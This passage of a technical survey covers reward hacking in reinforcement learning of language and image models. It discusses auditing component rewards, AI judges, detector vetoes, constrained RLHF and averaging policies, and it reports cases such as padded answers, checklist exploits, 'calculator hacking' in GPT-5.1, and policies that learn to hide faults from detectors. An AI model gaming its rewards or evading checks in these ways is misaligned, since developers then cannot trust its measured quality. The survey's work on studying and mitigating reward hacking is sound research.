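Training pushes the total up, so a rise shows only that the optimisation is working. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on checklists for chat answers in two ways. One run used the ordinary checklist total. The other sorted the criteria into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style, normalised each group's score separately, and weighted the groups equally. The checklist total was almost the same in both runs throughout training, but over the last 200 of 600 steps, the win rate on Arena-Hard averaged 67.4% for the ordinary total and 72.5% for the balanced version.

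The ordinary total score kept rising, while its communication style component stayed flat. Within that component, conciseness scores fell steadily because the model was adding irrelevant or repeated material to satisfy more criteria. A component that combines several qualities can therefore hide a decline in one of them, just as the total can.

An audit starts by recording every component reward for every rollout, along with the output. Averages might show high grounding and low accuracy, but they can't show how often the grounding reward went to wrong answers. The logs can also show each component's spread and its correlation with the advantage. In the mathematics shortcut, separate curves were enough to show format and length rising as accuracy fell. Verma also recommends logging the search queries, parsing errors and reward code version, so that developers can rescore old outputs after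 changing a reward.

The next step is to check what each component rewards. The goblin investigation did this by comparing outputs for the same task with and without a suspicious feature. When a component is an AI judge, developers can have a stronger judge grade the same criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes tracking the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. If the gap between the two judges' scores grows during training, a constant difference in strictness can't explain it. The stronger judge can still be wrong, and the two may share a bias.

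Researchers have to suspect a feature before they can test for it. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent to search for such features by comparing early and late rollouts. The agent received the prompts, outputs, checklists and total scores, but not the clean score and bonus separately. It detected the shortcut in all six runs where the policy had learned one, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six. The comparison includes only runs with reward hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

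*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regular checks of an agent's rollouts during training, and a grader that sets the reward for any confirmed hack to zero before advantages are computed. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts, but this figure excludes any hacks the grader missed.

Auditing the components cannot detect a fault that none of them measures. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained model beat its starting model when strong AI judges used the checklist, but lost to it when judges of the same class compared the answers without the checklist. The checklist had left out problems such as irrelevance and a lack of factual precision. Developers therefore also need to compare whole answers, ideally with human judges, and to include prompts where the added reward did not apply.

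OpenAI has since tested a broader check. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next response, and audit the results for unfamiliar problems. They report that this would have exposed "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, before release. The method was less reliable at predicting how often a known fault would occur. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

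## Conditions, vetoes and limits in place of a plain sum

In a plain sum, a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another. Developers can prevent some of this by changing the rule that combines the rewards. They can give a reward only when a condition holds, cancel a reward when a detector finds a known fault, or stop trying to raise a reward once it reaches a chosen level.

### Paying an easy reward only for correct answers

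In their GDPO paper, Liu and colleagues make an easy reward depend on a harder one:

easy reward paid = easy reward if the hard reward is at least t, and 0 otherwise

In their mathematics experiment, the hard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is 1. The easy reward is 1 for a response of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 for a longer one. Under a plain sum, a short wrong answer and a long correct answer both earn 1. With the condition, every wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 1 and a short correct answer earns 2, so length affects the reward only when the answer is correct.

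The condition can change which answers training reinforces. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains one short correct answer, one long correct answer and six short wrong ones. GDPO normalises the two rewards separately and adds them, which gives these advantages before the batch step:

| Rollout | Length reward for any answer | Length reward for correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.97 | 4.10 |
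| Correct but long | −0.85 | 1.27 |
| Wrong but short (each) | −0.19 | −0.89 |

Without the condition, the long correct answer is the only one that doesn't receive the length reward, so it has the lowest advantage in the group. Adding the condition gives both correct answers positive advantages.

The next table shows what happened when Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B both ways, with equal weights. "Too long" means over 4,000 tokens.

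| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME too long | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Average too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |

With GDPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The AIME gain equals about 1.4 of the 30 problems, but average accuracy rose too. With GRPO, the condition led to many more overlong answers, and average accuracy improved only when the length reward also had a lower weight. At a weight of 0.25, GRPO's average accuracy reached 70.6%, but 20.2% of answers were too long.

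Some of these gains probably come from allowing longer reasoning, which a small enough weight on length might also achieve. *What Broke & Why* argues that changing the weights of a plain sum only moves the exploit elsewhere. The GDPO results don't show whether this is true, because Liu and colleagues didn't try weights below 0.25 without the condition.

Two other experiments compared the same choices. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trains models to reason over long documents, with a checklist reward in addition to a correctness reward. The average benchmark score was 59.0 when the checklist reward applied only to correct answers and 57.1 when it applied to every answer. In the second case, the policy increasingly listed names from the documents that looked like the expected ones. Its combined reward was higher even though both component rewards were lower, because wrong answers also received checklist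 points. A developer choosing between the two models by combined reward would therefore have picked the worse one.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that limiting a length reward to correct answers made a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers shorter and more accurate. In the GDPO experiment, the answers got longer, so the effect on length depends on the model and the rest of the reward.

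The main drawback of the condition is that the policy gets no signal on the easy attribute until it meets the hard one. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. With the condition, every answer in those groups gets a reward of 0, so the groups contribute nothing to training. That is better than reinforcing short guesses, as a plain sum would. But the condition works poorly for an attribute that the policy needs to succeed at all, such as the format that lets a program read its answer.

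The condition has no effect when every answer in a group is correct, so it may not prevent the kind of collapse that Lee and colleagues saw when they gave a brevity bonus only to correct answers.

The condition also increases the reward a policy can gain from errors in the hard reward. A short wrong answer that passes the correctness check gains one point under the plain sum but two under the condition. This matters little when the check compares a final number with the known solution, but more when the hard reward comes from a reward model. A reward model's scores also provide no natural value for t.

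### Gates that depend on the prompt

A condition can also depend on what the user asked for. Ban and colleagues use this kind of gate in their recipe for image generators, which has four parts:

- A preference reward, from either PickScore or their own reward model.
- A faithfulness checklist. A Gemini model turns each prompt into yes/no questions about what the picture should contain, 18 on average. If the answer to "is there a skull?" is no, "is the skull tiny?" automatically fails. The reward is the share of questions answered "yes".
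- A constraint checklist, which asks whether the picture is free of things the prompt excludes or didn't request. This reward is active only for prompts that call for strict adherence.
- Two hack detectors, one for garbled or needlessly repeated text and one for pictures that drift towards photographic realism when the prompt specifies another style.

The constraint reward needs a gate because an unrequested detail isn't always a fault. Adding a woman or some roadside flowers may improve the picture when the prompt asks for an Impressionist country road, but any scenery is a mistake when it asks for a pixel-art spaceship with no background. A classifier labelled 31% of the 10,000 training prompts as strict.

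Two of the researchers labelled 400 other prompts to check the classifier. They agreed with it on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases. They disagreed with 20 of the classifier's 120 strict labels, so the constraint reward may have been wrongly applied to about a sixth of the pictures it scored.

The gate still made a clear difference. The table shows how often a Gemini judge preferred the trained FLUX.2 model to the original. The first row is a baseline that uses only preference and faithfulness rewards.

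| Constraint reward | With their own preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| On every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| On strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |

With PickScore, applying the constraint reward to every prompt was worse than leaving it out, and the gate brought the result back to about the baseline. On 791 prompts from a separate benchmark, Ban and colleagues tested only the models trained with their own preference model. The win rate was 55.6% without the constraint reward, 49.9% with it applied to every prompt and 56.3% with the gate. The reward's benefit therefore depended on applying it to the right prompts. Sample pictures suggest that the ungated reward did worse because the policy removed harmless background detail, in one case leaving a flat white field.

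### How the veto works

The detectors can only cancel reward from the preference model. Before the rewards are combined, Ban and colleagues normalise each one over the whole batch, so a preference score z of 0 is average for the batch. They then calculate

preference reward after veto = z − v × max(z, 0)

where v is 1 if any detector that applies to the prompt finds a fault, and 0 otherwise. A fault reduces a positive score to zero and leaves a negative score unchanged.

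The table compares the veto with a simpler rule that adds one point for passing the detectors. The preference scores are invented.

| Picture | Preference score z | With veto | With one point for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking, with a fault | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Good, no fault | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Dull, no fault | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dull, with a fault | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The striking but faulty picture still wins, because its preference score outweighs the extra point it loses. The point also creates a new way to earn reward, since a policy could collect it by making pictures so dull that no detector flags them, or by finding a pattern that the detector wrongly accepts.

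The veto adds no such target because it cannot raise a picture's score above what the preference model gave it. If the detector misses a fault, the picture simply keeps that score. Clean pictures can still move up relative to faulty ones, since training compares the pictures for each prompt, but being clean does not raise a dull picture's own score.

The policy can still benefit from a fault that the detector catches. If garbled text raises the preference score from −0.5 to 2.0, the veto only reduces the gain from 2.5 to 0.5. The veto can also have no effect on prompts that the generator handles badly. Suppose the highest-scoring picture for a prompt has a fault and scores −0.2, while a clean one scores −0.8. Both scores are below the batch average, so the veto doesn't change them and the faulty picture still scores higher.

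The veto also gives the generator an incentive to hide faults from the detector, but hiding a fault only regains the reward that the preference model had already assigned. The detector compares each picture with one that the original generator made for the same prompt, which makes drift towards photographic realism harder to hide. It judges each pair in both orders, in case the order affects the result.

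### What the vetoes achieved

Ban and colleagues tested the detectors on FLUX.2 in several ways. The table gives percentage win rates against the original generator, as scored by two AI judges. Each cell gives the result with the team's own preference model, then with PickScore.

| Use of the detectors | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 / 58.1 | 56.2 / 61.1 |
| As an added reward | 52.6 / 41.9 | 47.3 / 41.1 |
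| As a veto on every prompt | 55.9 / 57.0 | 50.0 / 55.2 |
| As a veto where the fault applies | 63.5 / 57.1 | 56.7 / 58.5 |

The veto did much better than the added reward under both judges and with both preference models. On overall win rate, the model with vetoes was slightly ahead of the one without detectors in one of the four comparisons and behind in the other three. The two tied at 56.3% on the separate benchmark. The experiment shows that the detectors do less damage as vetoes than as an added reward, but it does not show that using them improves the pictures overall.

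The veto may still have reduced garbled text. Clean text was the reason for 9% of wins for the model with vetoes and 3% for the model without them. This fits the purpose of the text detector, but a share of wins doesn't show how often garbled text appeared. Averaging the two models' parameters gave a better win rate than either model alone.

The added detector reward did badly, which Ban and colleagues attribute to the policy learning to satisfy the detectors. Its weight may also have been too high. They tried only a weight of 1, and if they normalised the detector reward like the others, a rare fault would have brought a large penalty. When 5% of pictures have a fault, a clean picture gets a normalised reward of 0.23 and a faulty one gets −4.36. A smaller weight might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

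All these results come from one random seed, and the published intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts. For the Gemini judge and their own preference model, the 95% interval is 60.9% to 66.0% for the veto and 49.9% to 55.3% for the added reward, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. The corresponding intervals for the constraint reward overlap slightly, at 61.7% to 66.6% with its gate and 58.0% to 63.0% without it.

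The recipe also relies heavily on one pretrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, which answers both checklists, runs both detectors and is the backbone of the researchers' own preference model. If it fails to detect a visual fault, all four parts of the reward could miss it.

### Adding vetoes during training

A veto covers only the faults that someone thought to look for. Ban and colleagues first trained the FLUX.2 model without detectors, then wrote their detectors after examining its failures. They saw no clear reward hacking in their second generator, Ideogram 4, so they didn't test vetoes there.

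*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) automatically revises the checklists used to train language models. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a good answer to every prompt. At each training step, a judge compares the highest-scoring rollout with that answer. If the rollout has met a rule only superficially, the judge rewrites the rule or adds one banning the trick. Otherwise, it looks for a real difference in quality between the two answers and turns that into a stricter rule.

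Breaking any of the bans sets the whole reward to zero, so an answer that meets nine of ten rules but breaks a ban scores the same as one that meets none. This removes the incentive that remains under Ban and colleagues' veto, but wrongly detecting a broken ban does more harm, because it cancels the reward for everything the answer did well.

Li and colleagues report that CARE was the only method they tested whose win rate against GPT-4.1 answers kept improving through all 300 steps. That result reflects the whole method, including the stricter quality rules, so it doesn't show how much the vetoes contributed. GPT-4.1 answers of the same kind as those in the test also guided the training.

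*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) looks for new exploits by giving a language model several scored answers to the same prompt and asking it for flaws that appear in the higher-scoring ones. These flaws become penalties in later training. The method doesn't need an ideal answer for comparison, but the answers must vary, because their scores can't reveal a flaw that all of them share.

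For medical and other checklists, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts the veto in the judge's instructions. Each group of criteria ends with a clause naming a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. If an answer has that failure, the whole group scores zero, however many of its criteria the answer meets. The group scores are still added together, so an answer can make up for failing one group by doing well on another.

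### Holding rewards at a useful level

Conditions and vetoes need a specific attribute or fault to check. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) instead look for each reward's "proxy point", the score beyond which the reward stops tracking quality. They then train the policy to reach that score without exceeding it.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the words matched a reference reply. The other checked whether the line had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. The average of six other automatic measures, three of similarity to reference text and three of variety, stood in for true quality. The researchers chose these measures because the scores fall when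 either reward goes too high, and they don't present the average as a model of human preference.

The method has three steps:

1. Train policies on each reward alone, and record both rewards and the quality measure throughout.
2. Fit a surface that predicts quality from the two rewards, and find its highest point. In the experiment this was 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.
3. Train a new policy to reach those targets while staying as close as possible to the starting model.

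The third step uses the objective

maximise: −KL + m1 × (METEOR − 0.23) + m2 × (intent − 0.48)

The numbers m1 and m2 are Lagrange multipliers, weights that training adjusts. If the intent score is 0.44, which is 0.04 below its target, m2 rises in proportion to the shortfall. If the score rises above the target to 0.50, m2 falls. In the version that aims for the exact targets, m2 can become negative, and training then pushes the intent score back down. The researchers kept the multipliers' effect between −1 and 1 to avoid extreme updates.

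This version had the best quality at the end of training. A version that treated the targets as minimums was nearly as good, although its intent score kept rising past the target. Both beat PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues used the best of 10 settings for PPO. The exact-target version also remained more stable than PPO when they trained for three times as long. A version that maximised both rewards with the targets as ceilings did worse, and in one run its multipliers and rewards oscillated together.

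The best joint targets for the two rewards differed from the proxy points found for each reward alone, and training towards the joint targets worked better. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to correlation between the rewards. If raising METEOR also raises intent, a policy that reaches METEOR's own proxy point may already have passed the useful level of intent. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only one pair of rewards and didn't vary the correlation.

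The targets have to be fairly accurate, because setting them 10% too high or too low reduced quality. To find them, the developer has to apply a trusted measure of quality at many points during training. Automatic measures make this easy, but human judges have to do a new round of ratings at each point. A developer with such a measure could instead stop training when quality peaks, but Moskovitz and colleagues object that different rewards stop being useful at different times, so no single stopping point suits them all.

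They also tried adjusting the targets during a single run, guided by the trusted quality measure. This took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. The method still needed that measure, and in one run it settled on targets that were not the best available.

### Later work on limits

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested constrained training on a larger model with 7 billion parameters. The experiments used one proxy reward model at a time and a gold model to measure true quality. The constraint held the proxy score near its target, but the gold score kept changing. The average proxy score can stay the same while quality falls, if the policy replaces good answers with bad ones that the proxy overrates.

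Other measurements by Dai and colleagues support this explanation. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when answers contained only word choices that were plausible given the proxy's training data, and on 58.1% otherwise. They therefore propose penalising the implausible word choices directly.

Their test is only partial evidence about the earlier method. It used only one reward, and they describe their version as keeping the reward below the target, which may make it closer to the ceiling version that Moskovitz and colleagues found unstable. Dai and colleagues also report instability from the multipliers.

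Other researchers use limits to guarantee a minimum standard, without trying to find the point where a reward stops tracking quality. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the best-known example, Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a threshold. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) instead maximises safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness. In its test, which involved choosing between two existing answers, the shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006 and the safety score rose. The test used the same learned reward models for training and evaluation, so it shows that the constraint worked as intended but doesn't establish that the answers were better.

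In that paper's exact solution, the constrained policy is the one that KL-penalised training would produce on a weighted sum, with the final multipliers as the weights. A limit therefore saves the developer from choosing weights, but the developer still has to choose the level of the limit. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) shows that the model becomes more helpful and less harmless as the permitted level of harm rises.

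Some later work concerns the multipliers. The theory behind the method Moskovitz and colleagues used guarantees only that the average of the policies over training approaches the solution, so the last policy may still oscillate around it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an algorithm meant to make the last policy converge too. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm is above the limit. This avoids the oscillation, but the developer has to choose the size of the penalty.

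Limits on averages also allow rare but serious failures. If one answer in 100 has a harm score of 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.05. Some successors to Safe RLHF therefore constrain the whole distribution of harm scores.

### Choosing between them

The three methods fail in different circumstances, so the choice depends largely on what the developer can measure reliably.

| Method | What it assumes | What the developer has to set | How a policy can exploit it |
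|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A reliable check of the harder attribute, which the policy sometimes passes | The threshold, and the weight of the easy reward | Fool the check and collect both rewards |
| Veto | A known fault and a detector that recognises it | The detector's questions, the prompts they apply to and the rewards they cancel | Hide the fault, or switch to one that no detector covers |
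| Limit at the proxy point | A trusted measure of quality, and average scores that continue to reflect it | A target for each reward, and how fast the multipliers change | Keep the average on target with worse outputs |

A condition suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, while a veto suits open-ended tasks in which the developer has already seen a specific exploit. Proxy points are harder to use with ordinary reward models. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a target found for one reward model doesn't apply to its replacement. METEOR and the intent score do have fixed scales.

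Researchers tested these methods on different tasks, so readers can't rank them by their results. Developers can also combine the methods, as Ban and colleagues did with gates and vetoes. But they still added the preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards with equal weights, so a high enough preference score could make up for objects missing from a picture.

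## Combining trained models instead of rewards

A developer can also train a separate policy on each reward and then combine the policies. This lets the developer wait until after training to choose a balance between, say, beauty and faithfulness. The same method works for policies trained on different mixtures of rewards.

### Averaging the parameters

The simplest way to combine policies is to average their parameters, as WARM does with reward models:

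combined parameters = λ1 × θ1 + λ2 × θ2 + ... + λn × θn

Each θ is one policy's full list of parameters. The λs are non-negative and add up to one.

Here too, the networks have to start from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning then moves them only a short distance, over which the rewards tend to change smoothly. In an invented example with two parameters, the first reward peaks at (1, 1) and the second at (−1, 1), and each falls with the square of the distance from its peak.

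| Policy | Parameters | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | (0, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| Trained on reward 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | −4 |
| Trained on reward 2 | (−1, 1) | −4 | 0 |
| Average of the two trained policies | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

The two trained policies have a mean score of −2 on each reward, but the averaged policy scores −1 on both. Averaging cancels their opposite changes to the first parameter and keeps the change they share in full. Training on the sum of the rewards would also have ended at (0, 1).

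The two methods give different results if the rewards have different scales. Multiplying reward 1 by nine moves the best policy for the sum to (0.8, 1), close to the first policy. The multiplication doesn't move the peak of reward 1, so the averaged policy stays at (0, 1). Averaging the policies therefore avoids the problem of unequal scales, but a policy that has moved further from the starting model has more influence on the result.

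### Rewarded soups

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, first applied this idea to policies trained on different rewards. Their working assumption is that, on every reward, an averaged policy scores at least as high as the weighted average of the original policies' scores. They prove that the method is close to optimal for simple quadratic rewards, like those in the example, and test it experimentally on others.

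Their image experiment used a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two aesthetic reward models, ava and cafe. They generated 10,000 pictures and, for each reward model, fine-tuned a separate copy of the generator on the half it scored higher. Training on ava's half raised both scores, while the policy trained on cafe's half did poorly on ava. Averaging the two policies with different values of λ gave better combinations of scores than training on weighted sums of the rewards did. An average with 10% or 20% of the weight on the cafe policy beat the ava policy on ava.

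This is limited evidence about reward hacking. Each copy learned from a fixed set of pictures, so it had little opportunity to discover exploits, and the same reward models were used for both training and scoring.

In other tasks, averaging was about as good as training on a weighted sum, or slightly worse. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, averaging gave a somewhat worse range of trade-offs for news summaries and a slightly better one for Reddit summaries. Averaging can also cancel what the policies have learned. Ramé and colleagues trained three policies to locate small, medium and large objects in pictures, and the average of the three performed only as well as the starting model.

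### Averaging two reward recipes

Ban and colleagues average two parent policies with equal weight as the last step of their recipe for FLUX.2. They trained one parent without the fault detectors and the other with the detectors as vetoes. As a control, they averaged the checkpoints from steps 60 and 90 of the run with vetoes. The table gives percentage win rates against the original generator. Each cell shows the result with the team's own preference model, then with PickScore.

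| Model | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent without vetoes | 64.2 / 58.1 | 56.2 / 61.1 |
| Parent with vetoes | 63.5 / 57.1 | 56.7 / 58.5 |
| Average of two checkpoints from one run | 64.4 / 56.1 | 54.7 / 56.8 |
| Average of the two parents | 66.0 / 62.6 | 57.2 / 62.3 |

The average of the two parent models did best in all four comparisons. On a separate set of 791 prompts, it scored 60.1%, while both parents scored 56.3%. On the public leaderboard, it scored 1,202 and the parent without vetoes scored 1,190, but this 12-point difference is smaller than the average's 13-point margin of error.

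The individual gains are small. For the Gemini judge and the team's own preference model, the 95% interval is 63.5% to 68.3% for the averaged model and 61.7% to 66.6% for the better parent. The improvement is more convincing because it appeared with both preference models, and so with two different pairs of parents.

The control doesn't show that different rewards caused the gain. Two checkpoints from one run are probably more alike than policies from two separate runs, even if those runs use the same rewards. Averaging two runs with the same rewards and different seeds would have been a better test.

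Ban and colleagues also compared the two parents' failures on 1,000 prompts. The parent without vetoes clearly lost to the original generator on 204 prompts, and the parent with vetoes on 234. Both lost on 92 prompts, compared with about 48 expected if their failures were independent. Even so, most of each parent's failures were on prompts where the other did not clearly lose.

| Prompts | Number | Averaged model's win rate |
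|---|---|---|
| Only the parent without vetoes lost | 112 | 56.0% |
| Only the parent with vetoes lost | 142 | 39.7% |
| Both parents lost | 92 | 30.4% |

Chance probably explains at least some of the 30.4% in the last row. Some of the losses the parents had in common were probably close or unlucky, so any similar model would win some of them on another attempt. The paper doesn't report the control model's win rate on the same 92 prompts, which would show how much of the recovery was due to chance rather than averaging.

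### Combining policies during generation

Another option is to keep the policies separate and combine their predictions while they produce a picture. If two policies match the exact solution for KL-penalised training, with the same starting model and β, and the weights add up to one, then

(probability under policy 1)^w1 × (probability under policy 2)^w2

is proportional to the starting probability multiplied by e^((w1 × r1 + w2 × r2)/β). This is the solution for training on the weighted sum, so the developer can choose any weights without retraining.

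Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply the same idea to each step of removing noise. Each policy predicts a mean and a variance for the slightly cleaner picture. Their method, MSDDA, combines them as

1 / variance = w1 / variance1 + w2 / variance2
mean = variance × (w1 × mean1 / variance1 + w2 × mean2 / variance2)

If two policies predict means of 1 and 3 with variances of 1 and 4, combining them with equal weights gives a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 1.6. The combined mean is closer to the mean predicted with the smaller variance.

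Zhang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with one policy trained on ImageReward and one on an aesthetic score. The table gives the ImageReward score, then the aesthetic score. The original generator scored 0.22 on ImageReward and −0.15 on the aesthetic score.

| Weight on ImageReward | MSDDA | Averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.24 / 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 / 0.26 | 0.38 / 0.04 |
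| 0.8 | 0.65 / 0.02 | 0.65 / −0.12 |

MSDDA matched or beat parameter averaging on both scores at every weight, but it took 10.14 seconds per picture, compared with 5.08 for parameter averaging, because it runs both policies. The test used only 25 prompts, all about coloured objects, and the scores came from the same rewards used in training. The two policies also had different noise settings, which may have put parameter averaging at a disadvantage.

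Zhang and colleagues prove that their combination is exact, but only for an objective they define separately for each step. They trained their policies with an existing method that has a different objective, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the experimental results.

### One model with the outcomes as an input

*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a single generator that can favour different attributes on request. It starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a single label covers all of a picture's attributes. If people preferred picture A for its beauty even though picture B matched the prompt better, DPO also reinforces A's weaker match.

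Their method, MCDPO, gives the generator the outcome on each attribute as an additional input. For this pair, the outcomes are "win" on beauty and "lose" on prompt match, and training favours A. Training also uses the pair with the outcomes reversed, and then favours B. After training, the developer can request a win on every attribute or only some.

Jang and colleagues used five outcomes for each pair: the human choice and the comparisons by an aesthetic score, CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. During training they randomly replaced some outcomes with "tie" to keep easy attributes from dominating. This step lowered the win rate against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 96.0% to 91.8% on the aesthetic score and raised it from 49.2% to 57.6% on CLIPScore.

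The next table compares methods trained on the same amount of data. The average is the mean win rate across six automatic scores. It was recalculated from the individual win rates because the paper's printed average for the merged DPO policies, 63.8%, doesn't match them.

| Training | Average win rate | CLIPScore win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| Ordinary DPO, pairs without conflicts only | 78.7% | 62.8% |
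| Merged DPO policies, one per attribute | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| Merged policies with MCDPO's additional input, one per attribute | 63.1% | 32.3% |
| MCDPO | 81.4% | 57.6% |

Removing the conflicting pairs accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary DPO, but it discarded 82% of the data. MCDPO can also learn from the conflicting pairs. When Jang and colleagues trained only on those pairs, MCDPO averaged 77.0%, compared with 59.0% for DPO.

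Four of the six scores also supplied outcomes for training. One of them, the aesthetic score, had a correlation of only 0.01 with people's choices in the training data, so the 91.8% is weak evidence that people would like the pictures. A human evaluation on 100 prompts is better evidence. Evaluators ranked MCDPO's picture first 46.5% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the next best of the five models. The method still depends on its scoring models, since a fault that raises all their scores would count as a win.

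### When averaging removes a fault

Each policy may already have exploited its own reward before the policies are combined. Liang and colleagues found that human-preference rewards tend to produce recurring styles and colours, while rule-based rewards lead to missing backgrounds and repeated structures. *Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore alone lowered its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.51.

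The formula for combining probabilities shows when such faults shrink. Suppose 1% of the starting model's pictures have a certain fault, and training on the first reward raises this to 50%. With equal weights, the result depends on the second policy:

| Share of faulty pictures under policy 2 | Share after combining |
|---|---|
| 50%, because both rewards favour the fault | 50% |
| 1%, because the second reward ignores it | 9% |
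| 0.01%, because the second reward penalises it | 1% |

Combining policies therefore works best against faults that only one reward encourages. It probably would not remove the malformed objects that Hong and colleagues saw in Janus-Pro, because these appeared with every reward they trained on.

Averaging parameters has a similar effect when the policies have not moved far from the starting model. Averaging two policies halves any change that only one of them made, whether that change is a fault or a useful skill. Halving a change can still be worthwhile if its benefit levels off as the change grows while its harm accelerates. For instance, half of a change might bring 75% of the benefit and 25% of the harm. But averaging a single policy with the starting model would also halve the change. Ban and colleagues don't report that comparison or how often the averaged model produced garbled text,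 so their results don't show whether averaging reduced reward hacking.

Averaging can also produce a policy that performs worse than any of the originals. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, the five policies with the additional input had CLIPScore win rates between 46.8% and 50.2%, but their average had a win rate of only 32.3%. This result contradicts the working assumption behind rewarded soups. All five policies had the same architecture and started from the same generator, so a shared starting model doesn't guarantee that averaging will work.

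In *Flow-OPD*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the average only as a starting point for further training. The averaged model, or student, generates pictures, and at each step it learns to imitate the prediction of the policy specialised in that kind of prompt. They report that the developers of the language models DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use the same approach. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the student reached 0.93 on GenEval and 93% on text rendering. Ordinary training on a mixture of rewards reached 0.73 and 83%, or 0.84 and 86% when it also started from the average.

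*Self-OPD* (2026) argues that separate specialists can lead to a model whose pictures each excel on a different reward, instead of all doing well on every reward. Fang and colleagues partly address this by having a policy trained for picture quality guide the student on every prompt. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) reports that a student with four teachers improved on all six measures, but individual specialists remained better on several of their own measures.

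### Training cost

The table compares the number of training runs for n rewards, assuming that a weight search tries five values for each ratio.

| Method | Training runs | Networks needed to generate a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Search over weighted sums | 5^(n − 1) | 1 |
| Averaged parameters | n | 1 |
| MSDDA | n | n |
| MCDPO | 1 | 1 |

With four rewards, averaging needs 4 training runs instead of 125. The developer can then test different values of λ by generating pictures, without further training. For two rewards, Ramé and colleagues calculated the expected reward if every weighting of the two were equally likely. By this measure, training on weighted sums needed many more than two runs to match the average of two policies.

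The advantage disappears if the developer already knows the right weights, because a weighted sum then needs only one run. Ban and colleagues needed two runs of up to 172,800 pictures each to produce their averaged model. *FlowMap-OPD* (2026) trained three specialists for 800, 1,000 and 1,500 updates, or 3,300 in total before combining them. It compares this approach with methods that train one model directly on all three rewards, with a limit of 1,500 updates. MCDPO took only 16 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the scoring models first had to compare every pair of training pictures.

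Testing values of λ takes little compute, which also makes it easier to overfit the evaluation, as can happen in a search over reward weights. Ban and colleagues avoided this risk at the averaging step by fixing the weights at one half.
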